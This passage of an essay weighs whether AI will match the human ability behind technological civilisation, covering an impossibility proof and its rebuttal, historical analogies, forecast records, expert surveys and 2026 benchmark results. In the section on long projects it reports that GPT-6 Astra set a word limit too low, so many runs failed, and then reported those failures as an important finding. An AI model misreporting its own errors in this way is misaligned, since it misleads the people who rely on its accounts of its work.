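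The proof depends on the difference between tractable and intractable problems. A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If a method takes n³ steps, an input of size 10 needs 1,000 steps and an input of size 100 needs a million. If it takes 2^n steps, an input of size 10 needs 1,024 steps, but an input of size 100 needs about 10^30. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

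Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. Each situation is a string of bits. She has to find a program, within a set length limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If there are four possible behaviours and people would show only one of them, chance is 25 per cent. With situations of 100 bits, a program that was right 25.01 per cent of the time could count as a success, and Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

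Other assumptions make the hypothetical engineer's task easier. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if her problem is intractable, the problem facing real engineers must be at least as hard.

To show that it is intractable, they use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this is intractable. The proof then goes as follows:

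1. Suppose that a fast method for Ingenia's problem exists.
2. Feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the questions as situations and the answers as human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than a coin, the perfect program exists. If not, it almost certainly doesn't.
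5. The method has therefore solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So there is no fast method for Ingenia's problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until somebody tests it rigorously. They also rule out building a mind one ability at a time, because anyone who could quickly make and combine the parts would have a fast method for making the whole.

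### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the mistake in the step from human behaviour to Perfect-vs-Chance. Ingenia needs a method that learns from what people do, but the proof assumes that her method also works on samples from any source a computer can quickly generate, including sources that look nothing like human behaviour. Someone might learn every human language and still fail to learn a cipher. The proof therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

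Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves follow the rules of the game, and the sentences people write mostly follow a grammar. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that no inductive bias makes it learnable.

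Guerzhoy also shows that the argument would rule out tasks that computers can already do. Replacing "human-like AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged. Yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The argument would even apply to sorting pictures into dark and bright ones, which is trivial.

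One possible repair is to look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages, for example, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the key. But that is difficult because the key is hidden, so it is little evidence about the difficulty of learning to reason. People also have limited working memory, so they usually carry out long procedures on paper. If the training data include the intermediate steps, the procedures may become much easier to learn.

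Language models pose a problem for the proof. Choosing the next word is a kind of human behaviour, and a model that chose at random from tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than once in ten thousand tries. By Hoffmann's formula, even the smallest model in the table typically gives the right token a probability of 13 per cent. Van Rooij and colleagues could correctly answer that success at one size doesn't refute their theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become more and more complex. But the theorem doesn't establish the size at which learning becomes impractical, and that size might be far beyond that of any situation a human can handle.

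Guerzhoy does not claim that learning human cognition from data is tractable. Nobody has proved that it is, and people may never find the right inductive biases.

Even a repaired proof would be about whether a machine resembles humans, and a machine can match human ability without resembling them. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles are all engines, although their inner workings have very little in common. A machine that designed better reactors than any human engineer, but by steps no human would take, would fail Ingenia's test and still have that part of the ability behind technological civilisation.

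## The record of forecasts made from an existing example

Without a theory to predict whether AI will match human ability, people have to judge partly by how similar hopes turned out. These hopes rest on the argument that if nature does something and people want to do it too, engineers will eventually learn how. Flight is the usual example in its favour. Fusion power and the alchemists' search for gold have been much less successful, but they are mentioned less often.

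### Flight and steam

Birds showed that something heavier than air can fly. Leonardo da Vinci drew flapping machines in the 1480s, but little came of the idea for three centuries. Around 1799 the English landowner George Cayley sketched a craft with fixed wings for lift and a separate means of propulsion, an arrangement no bird has. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal, who had studied storks, made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him. Orville and Wilbur Wright tested some 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and in December 1903 they made powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Someone in 1500 who predicted aeroplanes because birds can fly would have been right, but could not have worked out from birds when aeroplanes would arrive.

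The Wrights spent roughly a thousand dollars. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the US War Department for a piloted machine, which he launched twice in the autumn of 1903. It fell into the Potomac both times. The Wrights had learned to control gliders over hundreds of flights, while Langley's pilot had no such practice. The brothers relied on their own measurements because mathematicians were still working out the modern theory of lift.

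Muscles had always turned fuel into work, but the steam engine had no close model in nature, so it is better evidence of how far people can get without a theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine by 1712, although it turned less than 1 per cent of the coal's energy into useful work. John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of such engines by building a small one and changing one part at a time. James Watt patented a much better design in 1769. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824, and physicists settled the laws of thermodynamics around 1850, when steam locomotives were already crossing Britain.

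### Fusion, cells and gold

In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that the Sun gets its energy by fusing hydrogen into helium, and hoped that people would one day control the process. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that they would do so within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fuel pellet (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had put in (2.05), but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity supply. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, isn't due to run on its full fuel mix until 2039, and no power station yet runs on fusion.

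The Sun proves that fusion is possible, but nobody on Earth can use its method. Its core produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, and its own weight holds it together. A power station needs a far more intense reaction in a far smaller space.

Every living cell consists of non-living molecules, so it must be possible to build one from such molecules. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium's whole genome from chemicals and put it into an existing cell, which the new genome then controlled. In 2016 they cut the genome down to 473 genes, but did not know what 149 of them did. By 2025 nobody had built a cell that could feed itself and reproduce without using working machinery from an existing one.

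The alchemists' example was natural gold, which many of them wrongly thought had slowly ripened from other metals underground. They believed that a skilled worker could speed this up. But no chemical reaction changes one element into another, so centuries of experiments with furnaces and acids could not have succeeded. Physicists made the first artificial gold in 1941 by firing neutrons at mercury, and it was radioactive. Glenn Seaborg, whose group made a tiny amount from bismuth in 1980, estimated that their method would cost over a quadrillion dollars an ounce. At the European laboratory CERN, collisions between lead nuclei made about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold over four years.

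### What separated the quick from the slow

| Goal | Result | Did partial success pay? | Were trials cheap? | Did it need new theory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | 1712 | Yes, from the first engines | Fairly | No |
| Powered flight | 1903 | Hardly, but gliders taught a lot | Yes | A little |
| Fusion power | Not yet | No | No | Some |
| Cell from non-living parts | Not by 2025 | Only for some of the parts | Yes | Probably |
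| Gold from other metals | 1941, in traces | No | Yes | Yes |

Money from partial success seems to have helped most. A mine owner with coal to spare could profit from a very bad steam engine, and those profits paid for better ones. A power company has no use for a fusion reactor that returns half the energy it uses. Cheap trials helped the Wrights but not the alchemists, whose methods could not have worked. Demand also matters. A drug company that wants a cell to make insulin can alter an existing one, so it has little reason to build one from scratch.

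Five famous cases chosen with their outcomes already known are not a fair sample, so the comparison is weak evidence, but AI now looks more like steam than like fusion. Developers already sell unfinished AI, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts Anthropic's revenue in September 2026 at a rate of around $65 billion a year. Developers can also test an idea on a small network before paying for a large one. The brain, unlike the Sun, works without extreme heat or pressure, at body temperature and on about 25 watts. Little of this helped AI researchers in the 1970s, when their programs earned almost nothing and the British and American governments cut their funding.

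AI developers should worry about repeating the alchemists' mistake of pursuing a possible goal with a method that could not reach it. If Tenenbaum is right that there is far more to intelligence than language, a company that trains only on text could improve its models for decades without finding the rest. People may also be able to make something, as they now can with gold, and still have no reason to. A machine that matched one engineer but cost a trillion dollars a year would show that matching human ability is possible, but it would be too expensive for anyone to build another.

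### Predictions that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, whose program had proved theorems in elementary logic, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved "within a generation". Simon and Minsky were extrapolating from a few early programs that had done seemingly hard things surprisingly soon but turned out to be very difficult to extend.

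Chalmers lists several later forecasts. In 1993 Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 2005 Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Neither deadline has passed yet. In a 1996 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky used trends in computer hardware to predict a singularity, meaning a runaway growth in machine intelligence, by 2021. He later marked the essay as obsolete, and 2021 passed without a singularity.

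In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and found that over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date in that range is soon enough to be exciting, but forecasters won't have to explain a wrong prediction for many years.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that pioneers of one method after another had made optimistic predictions and then been disappointed. Many of those predictions had not been obviously unreasonable, so he thought their failure should lead us to "reassess our prior beliefs in significant ways". He still thought the balance of considerations distinctly favoured the view that AI would eventually be possible.

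A simple calculation shows how much the failures should count against the undated claim. Suppose that in 1960 someone was 90 per cent sure that machines would one day match people, and thought this equally likely to happen in any of the next ten decades if it happened at all. By 2020, six decades had passed without it. The person had originally given a probability of 0.9 × 4/10 = 0.36 to success in the remaining four decades, and 0.1 to "never". The chance that it would still happen was therefore 0.36/(0.36 + 0.1), or about 78 per cent. If the person had spread the 90 per cent over thirty decades instead, the chance would have dropped only to about 88 per cent.

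The long wait therefore gave anyone who had not expected quick success a real but modest reason for doubt. It should have raised much more doubt among people who shared Simon's timetable. This assessment does not cover evidence from after 2020.

### Predictions that came too late

Sceptics have a poor record too. On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* reasoned from the slow evolution of birds' wings that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. The Wrights flew ten weeks later. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". A team in Chicago had a nuclear reactor running by 1942. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told a reporter that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. Nineteen years later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

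The most lopsided recent errors are in forecasts about mathematics. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. A year later, the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. By November, AI systems had also helped to produce the machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Todd had put the chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

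Todd checked forecasts by several groups against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and their forecasts would have been fairly accurate if what they promised in six months had been expected in six to eighteen.

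AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, only one came true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing public predictions, which are bound to include many of the rashest, while much of Todd's evidence comes from test scores and revenue. Hinton's forecast was also about a whole job, which is much harder to automate than reading a scan.

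One forecast of very fast progress has been more accurate than either list would suggest. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. Todd's estimate is 70 to 90 per cent.

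### What researchers say when asked

Surveys avoid the problem of choosing memorable quotations, though they have others. The table gives the main ones.

| Survey | Number who answered | What machines would have to do | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Michie, 1972 | up to 67 | Show intelligence at adult human level | 50 years or more |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | More than 50 years |
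| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Do most human professions as well as a typical person | 50% chance by 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by about 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 50% chance by 2047 |

The details of the two oldest polls come from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It prints Michie's results as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. In that case, 18 of the 62 expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 44 said fifty years or more. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that a majority gave the longer answer, which fits this reading.

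Müller and Bostrom's sample leaned towards enthusiasts. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 from a list of the most cited AI researchers. Even so, the two groups' dates for a 50 per cent chance were only ten years apart, 2040 for the conference group and 2050 for the most cited researchers.

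The research group AI Impacts set a harder standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that machines would have to do every task better than people and at lower cost. The group's estimate moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. It moved earlier again in a newer round, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes as "sooner than we thought".

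The wording of a question can change the forecast more than a year of AI progress does. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to full automation also needing economic deployment. That can't be the whole explanation, because AI Impacts asked whether people could automate the occupations, not whether they would. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and got a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

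The newest large set of expert forecasts comes from a panel set up by Murphy and colleagues. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the organisers asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. They defined it as a system on sale, at up to five times the cost of a person, that outdoes nine in ten professionals, as they performed in 2025, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and gave 2050 as the middle year if it did happen. Superforecasters gave 80 per cent and 2047. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

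A forecast date of 2050 is 24 years from 2026. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 was also 24 years away, and Müller and Bostrom's 2040 was about 27. These gaps are uncomfortably close to the habit Armstrong and Sotala found. Not every forecast fits, since the 2016 survey's date was 45 years away and prediction markets now centre on the 2030s. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which reviews five kinds of forecaster, reasonably concludes that none of them seems especially reliable about dates.

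### How many say "never"

The claim that AI will eventually match this ability has no deadline, so the share of experts who think it will never happen matters more than the dates the others give. Müller and Bostrom let respondents choose "never" instead of a year, and told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Because that assumption ruled out wars and bans, a "never" meant doubt that such AI is possible or that people could work out how to build it.

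Only 2 of the 170 thought the chance of such machines would never reach 10 per cent. Seven (4.1 per cent) thought it would never reach 50 per cent, and 28 (16.5 per cent) thought it would never reach 90 per cent. Two-thirds of the people invited did not reply, and sceptics may have been less willing to do so.

An odd result in the same questionnaire suggests some caution. When asked which research methods would contribute most to such machines, 17.8 per cent of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", more than four times the share who thought the chance would never reach one half. Some may have meant only that no single method would be enough.

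At the AI@50 conference, which many of the field's founders attended, 50 of 123 people (41 per cent) said that machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". But when the organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, only 21 per cent of those who answered said never, and 14 per cent said never when asked the same about the brain's overall architecture. The phrase "every other aspect" may have made people think of feelings or consciousness, which a machine doesn't need for parity.

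In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of a leading AI society about superintelligence, meaning machines much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. A quarter of the 80 who replied said it would never be achieved. Superintelligence is harder to achieve than parity with humans, so probably no more than a quarter thought AI would never reach parity.

The 2026 panel was not given "never" as an option. Its remaining 20 per cent covers real impossibility, but also arrival after 2100, a catastrophe or a ban, systems that cost too much, and disagreement among panellists about whether a system qualifies. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building such systems, Aguirre (2025) asserts that there is a strong scientific consensus that they are possible. The surveys broadly support this, though the founders' conference shows that the question was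 less settled twenty years ago. His claim that the vast majority of experts no longer find "decades away" tenable does not fit the panel's median of 2050.

### Disagreement about when

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

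Early in 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had seen how fast AI advanced in fields where a computer can check the answer, and he thinks AI research will go the same way.

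Two weeks later he published a conversation between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion of AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He had earlier appeared on the same podcast in an episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

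Patel and Erdil differ by about a decade on when machines will match the human ability behind technological civilisation, but neither doubts that it will happen. Both follow the same AI systems and argue with the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

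## How much of the ability AI systems have in 2026

The AI systems that Patel and Erdil were arguing about can already do part of what it takes to build a rocket or a city. SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, is an example of everything this involves. The company needed six years and four launches to get it into orbit. Its engineers had to learn subjects that were new to them, invent parts they couldn't buy, keep going after three failed launches, build and test real hardware, and divide the work among hundreds of people. Researchers have tested AI on each of these abilities, but they know much more about how well it invents things than about how well it works with hardware or in a team.

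### Learning an unfamiliar field

A language model that has read most of the internet may already know a subject that it seems to learn quickly. To avoid this in *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight new problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a model, and kept them secret so that developers can't train on them. A model has 40 hours on a single NVIDIA H100 chip for each problem, and sees the result of each experiment before it plans the next.

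Newer models make better use of those results. After 30 hours, 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs were still improving, compared with 43 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released about a year later. OpenAI's older model o1 usually settled on its first workable solution and spent the rest of its time adjusting the settings.

AI systems have made similar progress in games. In Slay the Spire, a card game, a player's early choices can decide whether a run fails much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from struggling with the game to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. Players have written many guides to the game, though, so some of this skill may come from those guides.

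Models seem to be worse at picking up an unwritten standard from examples. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch AI's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. It produced a chart crammed with information, while a human designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

### Original invention

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of invention, because the training text can't contain the solution to an open problem and a computer can check a proof. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a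 single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

On the same day, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate method is NP-hard. For example, an organiser might want to split a thousand people between two rooms so as to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. A fast method from the 1990s guarantees separating about 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best possible split, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof contains a completely new construction.

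In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from the usual estimate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also cites a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same kind of statement about a whole family of functions. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

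Invention in the laboratory has a lower success rate. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins designed with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 attached to their targets when researchers made and tested them. An 11 per cent success rate can be very useful to a laboratory that can test hundreds of candidates and keep the best, but it would ruin a company designing bridges.

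People had also picked nearly all of these problems, whereas an engineer who wants to build a rocket has to work out which problems to solve. Mathematicians had spent decades establishing that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving, and OpenAI drew up the list of 4,000 problems.

### Judging what to try

Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running to answer a question. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to measure this skill separately from programming. The tested model only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding model and the same 40 hours of computing as the tested models, and the best human attempt at each problem became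 the standard for judging the models.

If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20 hours, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The table gives the multipliers for some of the 20 models.

| Model | Compute multiplier (best human expert = 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 |

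The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is probably better than the experts by this measure, though the size of its lead is uncertain. It also cost $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for a human. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so the models have mostly become faster at matching an expert's result and have improved less at surpassing it.

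The experts still did some things better than Fable 5.1. The strongest of them first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to count a chance improvement as a real one.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. None contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human submissions, so this is weak evidence that AI lacks originality. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to get results from a new idea.

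*TasteVal* gives models the problem to work on, and models have done worse when they had to choose one themselves. In Anthropic's test TASTE, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 per cent, while human researchers agree with the preferred answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

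*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals from six models, based on what scientists had published by 2025, with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This comparison rewards predicting what people will do, so it is unfair to a model with a good idea that nobody else had. Anthropic's test has a milder version of the same problem. But when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff could judge the proposals by whether they would use them. They considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

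### Long projects

METR also measures how long a task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives this length as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length for GPT-5 fell to about 25 minutes.

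*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, and that task length has doubled every four months on the original chart. It also reports that models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

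Fable 5.2 can now sustain a single argument for more than a day. It built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the task required sustained, precise work more than invention.

AI systems fail at research projects in less obvious ways. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted groups, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By the autumn, Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.2,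 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a computer can check, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's best model, each met 65 per cent of the criteria that a human employee's work has to meet. Hong and colleagues count that as failing, because every piece of work would have gone back for revision. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it set their word limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

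A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. None of the six models reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt, reuse existing ideas and prefer their own output to better human work. These faults are serious in a long project, where people have to find and correct their mistakes. SpaceX reached orbit because its engineers found out what had gone wrong on each failed flight.

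Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also score about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, yet they are 17 points apart on real work, so benchmark scores are limited evidence of how well a system does real work.

### Physical work

*LLMs for Engineering* (Toby Simonds, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the rocket in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. Simonds connected language models to a simulator for high-powered rockets, the large model rockets that hobbyists and student teams fly. A model proposed a design, the simulator tested it, and the model could use the result to revise the design. The two tasks were to reach a particular altitude and to land at a particular spot. The best general models of early 2025 had extensive knowledge of rockets but made poor use of the simulator's results, and their designs stopped improving before they matched those of human experts. Simonds then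 trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion weights, by rewarding it for designs that flew well, and it outperformed both the larger models and the experts.

That is still very far from building a rocket. The simulator already contained the physics and scored every flight automatically, and crashes cost nothing. The model adjusted a familiar kind of rocket, so nobody had to develop an engine, weld a tank or find out why a valve had stuck. A small model could win because it practised on thousands of flights, whereas SpaceX could afford only four. Simonds also had to set up the training, so the result is better evidence of what reinforcement learning can do on a well-defined engineering problem than of whether a model can take up rocketry by itself.

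Robots can do some of the factory work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, and succeeded 96 per cent of the time. At that success rate, a robot that handled one part every ten seconds would make a mistake about every four minutes. A packing line might tolerate this if someone were there to correct the mistakes, but a line that assembles rocket engines couldn't.

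General-purpose language models can also control a robot, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them a simulated humanoid body and ten simple household and factory tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. This is impressive for a system that wasn't built to move a body, but most people could do these tasks nearly every time.

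Machines don't necessarily need manual dexterity to have the target ability. A chief engineer may never weld anything, and AI could direct human workers or specialised factory equipment. But under the more demanding reading, machines have to run a technological civilisation without people. Robotics is then one of the largest gaps, because machines would have to do physical work such as repairing power lines.

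### Working with others

Coordination has been tested the least. People building a city coordinate by agreeing on plans, settling disputes, hiring and training people, and noticing when one team's decision will ruin another's work.

The ORGWorld benchmark tests a small part of this ability. It puts AI agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they have to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). An employee who failed as often as Fable 5.2, on about three days in ten, would not keep the job for long. The large differences between models suggest that this skill is recent and most developers haven't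 caught up.

Jaffe and Sherburn happened to test a very small team. When Claude Opus 4.8 planned experiments and left the programming to another copy of itself, its compute multiplier was 0.84. When it did everything alone, its multiplier was 0.80, which is statistically indistinguishable, and the work cost about half as much. But a job that one worker can finish in 40 hours hardly needs a team, so the result is only weak evidence about projects too large for any one worker.

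### Reliability

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, measured how often the best models fail at things that people find easy. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. In one question, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant.

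These figures exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five slightly older models had answered wrongly. The kind of failure is more informative than the rate. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

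Small error rates matter a great deal in long projects. If a job has 100 steps and a worker gets each one right 97 per cent of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 5 per cent. People make mistakes too, but they can still build rockets because they inspect parts, test engines on the ground and check each other's calculations. A machine therefore has to notice most of its own errors, though it doesn't have to be nearly perfect at every step. For this reason, GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its failed experiment is more worrying than a miscounted mug.

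### The case that the gaps are closing

The remaining gaps could be ordinary weaknesses that will shrink as the others have, or signs that current AI lacks something it needs.

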